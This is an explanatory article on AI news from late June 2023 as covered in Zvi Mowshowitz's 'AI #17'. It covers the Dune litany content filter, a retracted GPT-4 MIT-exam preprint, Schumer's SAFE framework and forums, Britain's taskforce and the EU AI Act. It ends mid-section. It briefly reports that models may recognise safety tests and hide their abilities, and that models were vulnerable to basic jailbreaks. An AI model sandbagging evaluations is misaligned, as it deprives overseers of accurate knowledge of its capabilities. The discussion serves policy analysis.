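# AI policy and safety news in late June 2023, as covered in Zvi Mowshowitz's "AI #17: The Litany"

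## What was "AI #17", and what could AI models do in June 2023?

"AI #17: The Litany" is an edition of a weekly roundup of artificial intelligence news by the American writer Zvi Mowshowitz, published on 22 June 2023 on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase. He covered the week's product releases, research papers, political announcements and social media arguments, and gave his verdict on most of them, often in a line or two. The biggest news came from governments. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader of the US Senate, had presented a plan for AI legislation on 21 June, Britain had just chosen a head for its new £100 million AI taskforce, and the European Parliament had voted on its AI Act on 14 June.

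Mowshowitz, a former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, still writes the roundup every week. On thezvi, the blog's Substack site, he says he starts with what language models are and are not useful for, then turns to harms and benefits more generally, then new releases. He also covers catastrophic risk and the debate around it. He now considers himself a journalist, and he warns readers that he works too fast to check everything fully. In June 2023 he saw the weekly schedule as a partial safeguard, because it gave other people time to spot mistakes and let him hold a doubtful paper until the next edition.

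Most of the news concerned large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore answer questions, write code or hold a conversation. The company OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading lab did. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it.

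Mowshowitz shares that fear and distinguishes it from other worries about AI. Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans. "Mundane harms" is his name for harms short of catastrophe, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. He calls the everyday usefulness of AI systems "mundane utility", and he wants more of it. That week he complained that politicians in Washington seemed ready to address mundane harms with rules that would sacrifice a good deal of mundane utility without reducing extinction risk.

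The models' abilities were uneven. Chatbots in India were helping poor people navigate the legal system, while Bard, Google's rival to ChatGPT, reliably made up details when users asked it about a well-known financial journalist. A Microsoft team had trained phi-1, a tiny model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on textbook-quality material. It solved 51 percent of HumanEval, a standard set of short Python programming problems. Google DeepMind's RoboCat could learn to operate a new robot arm within hours, from fewer than 100 demonstrations plus data it generated by practicing. Mowshowitz thought robotics was still lagging but told readers not to count on that lasting. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's design. The programmer George Hotz had said in an interview that it consisted of eight models of 220 billion parameters each, which Mowshowitz passed on as speculation.

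### The litany

The title refers to the "Litany Against Fear", a short text that characters in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* recite to steady themselves. When users asked OpenAI's GPT models to recite it, the output broke off almost at once. When pressed about this, the model replied that it had no good reason to stop, started again, and broke off again. Mowshowitz joked that it was too afraid. Rewording the request sometimes worked.

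A reader, Jason Gross, posted better evidence in the comments. He sent the request through OpenAI's API, which lets a program query the model directly and returns a structured record along with the text. The reply was one token long (a token is the unit of text a model handles, usually a word or part of one). That token was "I", the first word of the litany. The record also included a "finish reason", which gives the cause of the output's ending. It is normally "stop", meaning the reply was complete, but here it was "content_filter". When Gross reworded the request, the model produced 44 tokens, nearly all of them an introduction that went along with the request, and then the text ended at the same "I" with the same finish reason.

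OpenAI's serving software fills in that field, so the record is close to direct proof that a filter outside the model cut the text. It does not show what triggered the filter, but most of the readers who tested it concluded that the trigger was copyright. One at first doubted this, because the models would repeat other protected text, but then found that passages from borderline works such as *The Great Gatsby*, which entered the American public domain only in 2021, were cut off too. That pattern would fit a filter using an outdated list of protected books.

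Another reader proposed a "glitch token" as the cause. This is a rare string that has its own token but hardly ever appears in the model's training data, and asking a model to repeat one can produce strange behavior, including sudden stops. An older OpenAI model recited the litany without trouble, and OpenAI had switched to a new set of tokens between the two models, which supports this idea. But the litany contains no known glitch tokens, so the reader had to suppose that whole phrases could have the same effect. The older model's success also fits the filter explanation equally well, if OpenAI had attached the filter only to newer models. The reader himself called Gross's record very suggestive.

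When asked, ChatGPT gave copyright as the reason. That was probably right, but it is weak evidence, because a model has no access to software that acts on its output afterward and can only offer a plausible guess. The same reader pointed out that ChatGPT had attributed its failures on real glitch tokens variously to being unable to see the text, to the word being offensive, or to a technical fault.

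### The perfect score at MIT

Mowshowitz spent more of the roundup on a different failure of checking. *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (Zhang, Florin and colleagues, 2023) appeared on 15 June as a preprint, a paper posted before other scientists have reviewed it. It reported that GPT-4, with the right prompting, got a perfect score on a test drawn from undergraduate courses in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers had collected 4,550 questions with solutions from problem sets and exams in 30 courses. The test set was 288 questions chosen at random from those that had solutions and no images.

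GPT-4 attempted each question in stages, stopping once its answer received full marks. It first answered without any help. GPT-4 then graded the answer from 0 to 5, given the question and the official solution. If the answer fell short, the next prompt included the three most similar questions in the collection as worked examples. Later prompts told GPT-4 to reason step by step, then to criticize its own answer, and then to answer as an expert in the field.

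A score computed this way can only rise, because each stage retries only the questions whose answers failed a check against the official solution. A student taking an exam isn't told which answers to redo. Suppose a model gets a question right 60 percent of the time, and that the tries are independent. The chance that all five tries fail is 0.4^5, or about 1 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99 percent. The model gets credit for that success only if someone who knows the answer picks it out. The table compares this arithmetic with the scores in the preprint.

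| Try | What the preprint's authors added | Score they reported | Plain retries at 60 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing (question alone) | 90% | 60% |
| 2 | Similar worked examples | 93% | 84% |
| 3 | Step-by-step reasoning | 95% | 94% |
| 4 | Self-criticism | 97% | 97% |
| 5 | Expert prompts | 100% | 99% |

Real tries are not independent, since a model that gets a question wrong once will often get it wrong again, so the last column overstates how well plain retrying would work. Even so, it shows that the rise from stage to stage is poor evidence that the prompting techniques work, because chance alone would produce a similar rise.

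The retries cannot explain the 90 percent on the first line, though. Three MIT seniors, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, write in *What follows is a critical analysis* that they found the preprint on the morning of 16 June, as it was going viral, and doubted the method within an hour and the data within two. They reran the cold-question stage and had people mark the answers by hand. Of the first 96 questions, about 58 percent were answered correctly and 32 percent incorrectly, with the rest invalid or mostly correct. They acknowledged that they had covered only a third of the test, that some of the markers were volunteers with doctoral-level expertise who had written in, and that nobody had double-checked the grades. Mowshowitz added that a replication can also fail because the people running it wrote worse prompts. But if the 96 questions were a fair sample, chance would move the result by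 about ten points either way, and the gap to 90 percent is more than thirty. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4 was too lenient in grading its own answers.

An appendix to the preprint supports the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues credited GPT-4 with solving 79 percent of the question parts that came with images, although the public version of GPT-4 accepted only text at the time. Some of those questions may have been solvable without the image, but it is hard to believe that four in five were.

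The students also found that about 4 percent of the test questions were unsolvable because they referred to missing diagrams or left out necessary context. The technology site Wccftech (2023) reported ten such questions, which would limit an honest score to about 97 percent. A perfect score therefore means that the grader passed wrong answers or that the right ones had leaked into the prompts. The students found that some answers had leaked because the collection contained duplicates and near-duplicates. A search for the three most similar questions sometimes returned the test question itself, or a near-duplicate, along with its solution, which GPT-4 could then copy.

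Mowshowitz's summary was that the researchers had told GPT-4 the answers as part of having it grade itself. This combines two separate faults. The worked examples revealed answers to the model, while the grading step used the solution only to decide when to stop asking. His conclusion holds either way, though he acknowledged that he deserved little credit for it because he had read the rebuttals before he saw the claim. He thought he would have found a claimed score of 95 percent doubtful enough to check, whereas 100 percent was a giveaway. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on extinction risk, who also had the opposite problem of repeatedly thinking an AI could not possibly do things that one had in fact done.

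Iddo Drori, the Boston University computer scientist who had posted the preprint, withdrew it on 24 June, two days after the roundup, with a note that permission to release the data had not been received. The same day, three of his co-authors, the MIT professors Armando Solar-Lezama, Tonio Buonassisi and Yoon Kim, published a statement that ended, "And no, GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree." In the passage that Wccftech quoted, they wrote that Drori had posted the work without the consent of many of his co-authors and after hearing about problems that needed fixing first.

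Permission to use the exams was also a problem. According to the summary in iSchools' *News Feature* (2023), Solar-Lezama told the *Chronicle of Higher Education* that MIT's instructors had never agreed to the use of their course materials, although Drori had assured him that they had. This is only Solar-Lezama's account of a dispute between colleagues. The students asked readers not to blame the undergraduates on the author list and held the supervising authors responsible.

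A sounder measure of how well GPT-4 could do university work came the next year from the Swiss technical university EPFL, whose researchers tested it on questions from 50 of their own courses. *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved up to 85 percent of the questions, but that figure counts a question as solved if any one of eight ways of prompting produced the right answer. The average was about 66 percent, not far from what the three students had found by hand.

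### Tao's forecast

In the same roundup, Mowshowitz noted that Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician and Fields Medal winner, expected AI to be skilled enough to co-author mathematics papers by 2026. Tao's essay, *Embracing change and resetting expectations* (2023), is more cautious than that summary. Tao described giving GPT-4 the opening pages of a new preprint and getting back half a dozen questions that an expert might ask at a talk. He also wrote that its mathematics often turned out to be nonsense on close inspection, and that he had to read it line by line because he could no longer spot a hopeless argument by its style. The bad arguments still tended to mention relevant ideas, which an expert could sometimes turn into a correct and original proof.

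He forecast that AI of about the 2026 level would be "a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research" if people used it properly and connected it to internet search, symbolic algebra software, and formal proof verifiers, which check every step of a proof mechanically.

For a while progress looked slow. In September 2024 Tao tried a newer OpenAI model on hard problems and said it was like advising a mediocre but not completely incompetent graduate student. OpenAI's *Terence Tao* (2026) reports that by March 2026 he was using ChatGPT regularly, for instance to produce code and images for a paper on the prime factors of consecutive integers. OpenAI had a commercial interest in publishing that profile, but mathematicians with no product to sell were also changing their minds. In February 2026 a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have their models solve ten research-level questions,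 and Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how the mood in the field had shifted from shock to something closer to wonder.

By September the news was arriving faster than people could write about it. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) says he was preparing a post when he heard that Fermat's Last Theorem had been formalized in Lean, a proof verifier of the kind Tao had in mind. A week later he was preparing another when he heard of an AI-assisted solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar award. In 2023 a commenter on the roundup had asked what would follow once AI could write "non-trivial" papers in mathematics and physics. Another reader found "non-trivial" too vague and contrasted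 it with a paper written purely by AI that settled a Millennium Prize problem.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with results on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other fields. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it produced results on about one in eleven. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day because of errors. Tao had also predicted "embarrassing mistakes". His main forecast came true on schedule and was, if anything, too modest, since he had expected a co-author and by October a model was producing the papers itself.

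## What did the American and British governments set in motion?

Mowshowitz was hopeful about Britain, where a man who shared his fears about AI had just been given £100 million to work with. He expected the US Congress to regulate the wrong things, and his gloom came mostly from a speech Schumer had given the day before the roundup.

### Schumer's speech

In a speech on 21 June 2023 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Schumer proposed principles for AI legislation, which he called the SAFE Innovation framework, and a new process for turning them into law. He called innovation the "North Star" but argued that it would slow down or even stop if people thought AI was unsafe (CSIS, 2023).

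SAFE stands for security, accountability, foundations and explainability. Security meant keeping AI away from hostile governments and criminal groups, but also protecting jobs. Schumer expected low-paid workers to suffer first, followed by programmers, bankers and lawyers. He compared AI to globalization, which he said had made the country richer on balance but eliminated tens of millions of jobs. Accountability applied to companies that track children, exploit people with addictions, let racial bias into hiring or use artists' work without paying them. Foundations referred to the foundations of democracy. Schumer warned that fabricated footage of candidates could discredit elections as early as 2024, and that China might write the rules for AI if America did not.

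He thought explainability might matter most. A user should be able to ask why a system gave one answer rather than another and get a simple reply. He wanted to require companies to make this possible without revealing their algorithms, which was the closest he came to proposing a specific legal duty. That duty would be very hard to meet because, as he acknowledged, even experts don't always know why a model answers as it does. A model can always produce a reason, but the reason may be a guess, as with ChatGPT and the litany.

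To write the laws, Schumer planned a series of "AI Insight Forums", at which developers, scientists, union leaders, civil rights advocates and skeptics would argue with one another while senators listened. He thought ordinary hearings, where each senator asks questions for five minutes, were too slow: "By the time we act, AI will have evolved into something new." Committees would still draft the bills. To lead the work, he had formed a group with fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Todd Young and Mike Rounds.

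Gregory Allen of CSIS asked Schumer about foreign efforts such as the EU's AI Act. He replied that none had captured the world's imagination and that other countries would follow a good American law. When Allen asked how long it would take, Schumer said "months" would be the proper timeline.

### Was extinction risk on the agenda?

Mowshowitz wrote that there was "zero indication anywhere that extinction risks will be part of the conversation." He had apparently not read the speech itself and was relying on a *Washington Post* report that called it "light on specifics".

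His claim was wrong, because Schumer listed "guarding against doom-day scenarios" among the topics for the forums, and early in the speech he named "the risk of being unable to manage this technology altogether" as one of AI's real dangers. Both phrases are in the prepared text, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*. He also listed "transparency, explainability and alignment" as a topic, but that is weaker evidence because he may have meant something else by "alignment" than people who worry about extinction do. They mean making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. The one time Schumer spoke of aligning algorithms with "our values", he was talking about elections.

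Mowshowitz was more accurate about the speech's emphasis. Schumer gave doomsday scenarios a few words in a long speech, and none of his four principles was about them. He spent far more time on jobs, elections and bias, and he described no bill. President Biden had given a similar impression on 20 June, when he discussed AI at a meeting in San Francisco during a trip that also raised money for his reelection. Mowshowitz called the meeting a "nothingburger". In the next week's roundup, he mentioned Schumer's speech only to mock a *Washington Post* article that counted how often the senator had used particular words, and he did not correct his own mistake.

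### The forums

The forums ran behind closed doors from 13 September to 6 December 2023. More than 60 senators came to the morning session of the first, Axios (2023) reported, and the guests included Elon Musk, Bill Gates, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*, Schumer told reporters that everyone in the room raised a hand when he asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. The question was easy to agree on because it left open what that role should be.

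The four senators, writing as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, later published lists of participants and a summary of each forum in *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

| Date in 2023 | Forum | People listed | From the senators' summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Inaugural | 31 | All agreed that government had an important role |
| 24 October | Innovation | 21 | All wanted federal AI research funding to reach at least $32 billion a year by fiscal 2026 |
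| 1 November | Workforce | 15 | The speed and scale of the effect on jobs were uncertain |
| 1 November | High-impact uses | 16 | Several said that AI was already affecting areas such as housing and health care |
| 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 | Deepfakes and chatbots could mislead voters |
| 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 | Opaque algorithms could make it hard to assign blame for harm |
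| 29 November | Transparency and copyright | 19 | Users should be able to understand how a system reached its output |
| 6 December | AI risks | 17 | Concern about catastrophe varied substantially |
| 6 December | National security | 21 | America had to stay ahead of its adversaries |

In 2024 the senators listed the eighth forum as "Safeguarding Against AI Risks", but its title on the day was "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", according to Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*. By the time it was held, at least, Schumer's office was using "alignment" in something like Mowshowitz's sense.

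Schumer gave the first hour to long-term risks and the second to possible solutions. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), he recalled the open letter requesting a six-month pause, and asked whether AI could make it easier to create a deadly new pathogen or could surpass the smartest humans. He also brought up artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most mental tasks, and asked whether other countries would slow its development if the United States did.

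Schumer then asked everyone in the room for their p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. One participant found this "kind of surreal", according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). The answers varied widely, some people declined to give one, and Schumer would not tell reporters his own. Six months earlier, Mowshowitz had seen no sign that the subject would come up.

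The guests disagreed about as much as people in the field do. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about extinction, argued that we should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI systems. The computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote of "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe" in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023). Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, was also skeptical, and objected in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) to claims that AI developers were playing God. Schumer said afterward that some people were less alarmed than he had expected. Young told reporters that there were many gradations between "doomsday" and "not doomsday" and that he wanted a way to measure them, as the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’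 artificial intelligence* (2023) reported.

### The roadmap

Schumer had wanted committees to start introducing bills in early 2024, but the 31-page roadmap that the four senators published on 15 May mostly encouraged committees to "consider", "explore" or "develop" measures.

Its only large figure was a goal of spending at least $32 billion a year on non-defense AI innovation as soon as possible. The National Security Commission on AI, an earlier federal body, had proposed reaching that amount after spending $8 billion in fiscal 2024 and $16 billion in 2025.

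On safety, the senators encouraged companies to test their models thoroughly and not to release any that failed to meet industry standards. They asked committees to work out when the government should require testing before release, and to base any rules on what a system can do rather than on what its developer says it is for. In the chapter on national security, they wanted committees to define AGI, estimate how likely it was and assess how dangerous it would be. They also suggested a framework for deciding when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as it does nuclear weapons information.

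IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, praised the roadmap. Miller and Hendrix (2024) collected responses in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* and found that civil society groups mostly did not praise it. Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, objected that a year of closed-door meetings had produced a roadmap stripped of corporate accountability and protections for basic rights. The law professor Spencer Overton counted three uses of the word "bias", two of them in the appendix. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights was milder and called the roadmap "a first small step".

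Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, called the forums a "stalling tactic" that had diverted the momentum for regulation into a process dominated by industry. The participant lists support part of this. At the first forum, 19 of the 31 participants came from companies or their trade associations, counting Gates as part of Microsoft. At the eighth, 7 of 17 did. It is harder to say whether the forums delayed anything, because the Senate might have passed nothing without them either.

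Mowshowitz went through this document point by point in *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*. He thought the senators were heading in the right direction on extinction risk and asking good questions, but "on the answers? They punt." He was pleased that they wanted rules based on capabilities, but dismayed that "existential" and "catastrophic" appeared only once each, both in the appendix. Overton had made a similar complaint about "bias". In 2023 Mowshowitz had expected mundane harms to crowd out extinction risk. A year later, the senators' firmest commitment was to spending, and the people who cared most about mundane harms felt as neglected as he did.

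He understated the attention the forums gave to existential risk, writing that it had been a topic for at most part of the last two, when Schumer had built the whole eighth forum around it. He also wrongly described the $32 billion as emergency funding. The senators wanted emergency money only for the gap between existing spending and that target. He fairly complained that they had listed dozens of projects without pricing any of them.

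His most useful criticism was that rules based on what a model can do will fail if testing misses a dangerous ability. He listed more than a dozen ways this could happen. The testers might write poor prompts, or the model might need extra tools or a little more training before the ability shows. A more capable model might recognize the test and hide what it can do. It might also do something dangerous during training, before anyone has tested it. He still favored testing, but he would not rely on it alone for a model large enough to advance the state of the art.

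### Federal law since

That Congress ended in January 2025 without passing a broad AI law. Republicans had won the Senate, so Schumer was no longer majority leader. In April 2025 the next Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The roadmap had supported work on that problem. But the act is narrow and addresses a mundane harm, and it does not regulate how companies build or test powerful models.

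The executive branch has gone further. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would get access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the country has one in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It is hard to call the framework voluntary when the government can force a company to withdraw its models. Outsiders also cannot easily check how the framework works, since in early November the administration was refusing to release information about it, according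 to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals in Congress to regulate the most advanced AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the lightest and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its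 measures would take 18 months to start.

All three are much closer to what Mowshowitz wanted than anything in Schumer's speech. None is law, 41 months after Schumer said "months".

### Britain's taskforce

Britain moved faster than the United States. Rishi Sunak's government had announced its £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023. (A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, as GPT-4 can.) The taskforce was originally meant to build "sovereign" British capabilities in AI so that public services could benefit, according to CircleID's *UK Announces £100 Million in Funding to Help the Nation Build* (2023). By 18 June, when the government named Ian Hogarth as chair, safety research had become a key focus, and Britain was preparing to host the first global summit on AI safety.

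Hogarth was a technology investor who had founded the startup Songkick and co-wrote an annual report on the state of AI. That April, he warned in a *Financial Times* essay that "God-like AI" could escape human control and make the human race obsolete or destroy it. He used an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, reproduced in Longreads (2023), in which someone asks an advanced AI to make the oceans less acidic without poisoning the fish. The AI invents a catalyst that does this, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone slowly suffocates.

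*We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (Hogarth, 2023), published two months before the British government hired Hogarth, called for significant regulation and for turning the leading labs into something like CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European governments run together. Hogarth wanted legislators to question the heads of the labs under oath about their timelines and their confidence in achieving alignment. He owned a small stake in Anthropic, and wrote that although the company had invested heavily in alignment, it was "locked in the same race" as the others. He thought it would probably take a catastrophe to make governments take the danger seriously.

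In *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023), the British government said that Hogarth would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and that the taskforce would have the same freedom to act quickly as the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. AI companies had promised the AI taskforce early or priority access to their models. Hogarth agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools for making them safe.

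Mowshowitz called the taskforce the best shot at real progress on extinction risk. It had money, access to the prime minister and a chair who understood the danger, and he liked that it was recruiting through a simple online form, as he thought a startup would. He also thought there would be no second chance, since opponents would cite a failure against every later attempt. He described it as a £100 million taskforce for AI safety, and Hogarth used similar words in the appeal for recruits quoted in *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest*. The official announcement was broader and still included building British capabilities and seizing the opportunities of AI, but the taskforce went on to work on safety.

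Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute at the summit, and the United States announced its own institute the same week.

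The British institute has mainly tested models. In May 2024 it reported that all five large language models in one round of tests were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. It also publicly released Inspect, its testing software. Later that year, the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release, the kind of access the companies had promised in 2023.

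One of Mowshowitz's readers had pointed out that Sunak would probably lose the next election, and worried that a Labour government would shift its attention to bias and job losses. Labour won in July 2024, kept the institute, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It is a research body, not a regulator, so if its testers find a dangerous ability in a new model, they can warn the company and the government but cannot stop the release.

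## What did the European Parliament adopt, and could existing models have complied?

The European Parliament voted for its version of the AI Act by 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, a week before Schumer said that no foreign AI law had captured the world's imagination. The vote did not make the Act law. In the EU, the Parliament and the Council (which represents national governments) each adopt a position on a proposal from the European Commission, and negotiators then work out a common text. The Commission had published its proposal in April 2021. The Council had adopted its position on 6 December 2022, according to a negotiating paper from the Council of the EU (2023). Parliament's vote opened the three-way talks, which produced a political agreement in December 2023.

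Parliament's main addition to the Commission's proposal was a set of rules for foundation models, according to Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024). The proposal predated ChatGPT and mostly regulated AI by what people used it for.

### What was in the text

The Commission had sorted uses of AI into tiers. It would ban a few outright. High-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, would be legal if the provider met requirements like documentation and human oversight. Chatbots and deepfakes would mostly need a disclosure, and everything else would carry no new duties.

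Parliament kept the risk tiers and added more uses to the top two, banned and high-risk. The Commission had proposed banning social scoring by public authorities, and Parliament extended that ban to companies. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), its official summary of the vote, also lists bans on predictive policing, on indiscriminately collecting face images from the internet to build recognition databases, and on emotion recognition by police, border guards, employers and schools. New high-risk uses included systems meant to influence how people vote and the recommendation systems of major social media platforms.

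The most disputed issue was live facial recognition in public places. The Commission had proposed banning police from using it except in cases such as a search for a missing child or an imminent terrorist attack. Parliament's committees removed the exceptions. On the day of the vote, the center-right European People's Party tried to restore some of them and lost. Parliament therefore entered negotiations on the final law with a complete ban, but the Act that resulted lets police use live recognition in a narrow set of cases.

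The foundation model rules were in a new Article 28b, which appears in full on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Before releasing a model, a provider would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, check the training data for bias, write documentation for companies building on the model, and register the model in an EU database. Providers of generative models would also have to tell users they were dealing with an AI, guard against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on. The rules would also apply to free and open-source models.

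One clause required "appropriate levels" of several qualities, including interpretability and corrigibility. Alignment researchers call an AI system corrigible if it readily lets people correct it or shut it down. Regulators would have had to decide how much corrigibility was appropriate and how to measure it, questions that researchers had not settled.

Parliament set the maximum fine for a banned use at €40 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. A provider that broke the foundation model rules would risk a fine of €10 million or 2 percent of turnover.

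### The Stanford grades

Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) published grades for ten providers the day after the vote, in *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* They found 22 requirements in the draft and graded providers on the 12 they could judge from public information. According to their *Methodology*, they left out some requirements because they were trivial, such as giving the model's name, and others because they made little sense before the law existed. One of the omitted requirements was the "appropriate levels" clause, so the grades don't cover the part of the draft closest to Mowshowitz's concerns.

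Each requirement was worth 0 to 4 points, for a maximum of 48. The two lead authors graded everything separately and agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 (1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the level expected by chance). The whole group then settled the differences.

BLOOM, an open model from the BigScience research collaboration and the company Hugging Face, came first with 36 points. GPT-NeoX, another open model, was second with 29, according to The Decoder's *No foundational LLM currently complies with EU AI Act*. Google's PaLM 2 got 27, GPT-4 25 and Meta's LLaMA 21, according to Tech Brew (2023). Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023) reported that Anthropic got 7 and the German company Aleph Alpha came last with 5.

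As a simple example, the table lists the grades for Aleph Alpha's Luminous model, as given in Techzine's *Research*, alongside the standard for full marks in Bommasani and colleagues' *Rubric for Grading Foundation Model Providers’ Compliance*.

| Requirement | What earned 4 points | Luminous |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Specific sources, their sizes and the stages of training | 0 |
| Data governance | An explicit rule that data must pass governance checks | 0 |
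| Copyrighted data | Copyrighted material separated from the rest | 0 |
| Compute | Model size, training time and hardware, number of operations, context | 1 |
| Energy | Energy use, emissions, how they were measured, steps to cut them | 0 |
| Capabilities and limitations | A detailed account based on tests or examples | 1 |
| Risks and mitigations | Risks, mitigations, how well they work, why other risks remain | 0 |
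| Evaluations | Accuracy, unintentional harms, intentional harms, other factors | 1 |
| Testing | Internal results, outside evaluation, outside attempts to break the model | 0 |
| Machine-generated content | Disclosure, plus a way to identify the output elsewhere | 1 |
| Member states | Practice in each EU country | 1 |
| Downstream documentation | A clear way to get documents to developers | 0 |
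| **Total** | **48** | **5** |

Aleph Alpha scored 1 for compute because it had disclosed one of the four items, and 0 for risks because it had not published even a list of them. It also scored 1 for member states, where the rubric allows only 0, 2 or 4 points, so the graders apparently departed from their own scale.

These grades measure disclosure. A company could publish everything about a dangerous model and score 48, and Anthropic got 7 despite the heavy investment in alignment that Hogarth had credited it with. The total is also a poor guide to legality, because a provider that ignored one duty would be breaking the law however well it did on the other eleven. BLOOM would therefore not have complied either. But the rubric was the researchers' own reading of vague provisions, and a regulator might have accepted less than a 4.

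Most providers did badly on copyright, energy use, risk mitigation, and evaluation and testing. The draft required providers to explain why any remaining risks could not be reduced, and none did. Klyman told Axios that companies often did not disclose how well their safeguards worked, so "we cannot tell just how risky some foundation models are".

Open and closed models lost points on different requirements. GPT-NeoX, an open model, earned 19 of the 20 points for data and computing resources but only 10 of the other 28. PaLM 2, a closed model, earned 11 of the 12 points for deployment but only 16 of the other 36. Once anyone can download a model, its maker has little control over how people use it, whereas a company selling access can keep control and treat its training data as a trade secret.

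Bommasani and colleagues took the better of OpenAI's and BigScience's grades on each of the 12 requirements and got 42 points, so the two providers between them had already done most of what those requirements asked for. They concluded that many providers could reach the high 30s or 40s with plausible changes. That conclusion is fair for these 12 requirements, but they acknowledged that the ten they left out included some of the most substantive.

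Mowshowitz mostly agreed about the paperwork. Companies could write missing documentation and commission missing tests, and the member-state requirement might only take a one-page form. He thought copyright was the potential dealbreaker, because compliance there "could be fully impractical". He also worried that the draft was so vague that regulators would almost certainly choose an unreasonable interpretation.

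His worry about copyright applies more to the rubric than to Parliament's draft. To earn 4 points, a company had to separate copyrighted from uncopyrighted material in detail, which would be close to impossible for billions of web pages whose owners and licenses nobody has recorded. Parliament asked for a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the protected material, not a license for each work, but a company still can't write that summary without some idea of which data is copyrighted. The final Act mostly removes this difficulty because providers must summarize all their training content, protected or not. They also need a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which lets rights holders opt out of commercial data mining.

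The payments news site PYMNTS described a later test of the models' behavior instead of their makers' disclosures. Most models, including some from OpenAI and Meta, averaged at least 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, with weaknesses in bias and cybersecurity. These results are compatible with Stanford's, because a model can behave acceptably while its maker publishes almost nothing about it.

### What OpenAI asked for

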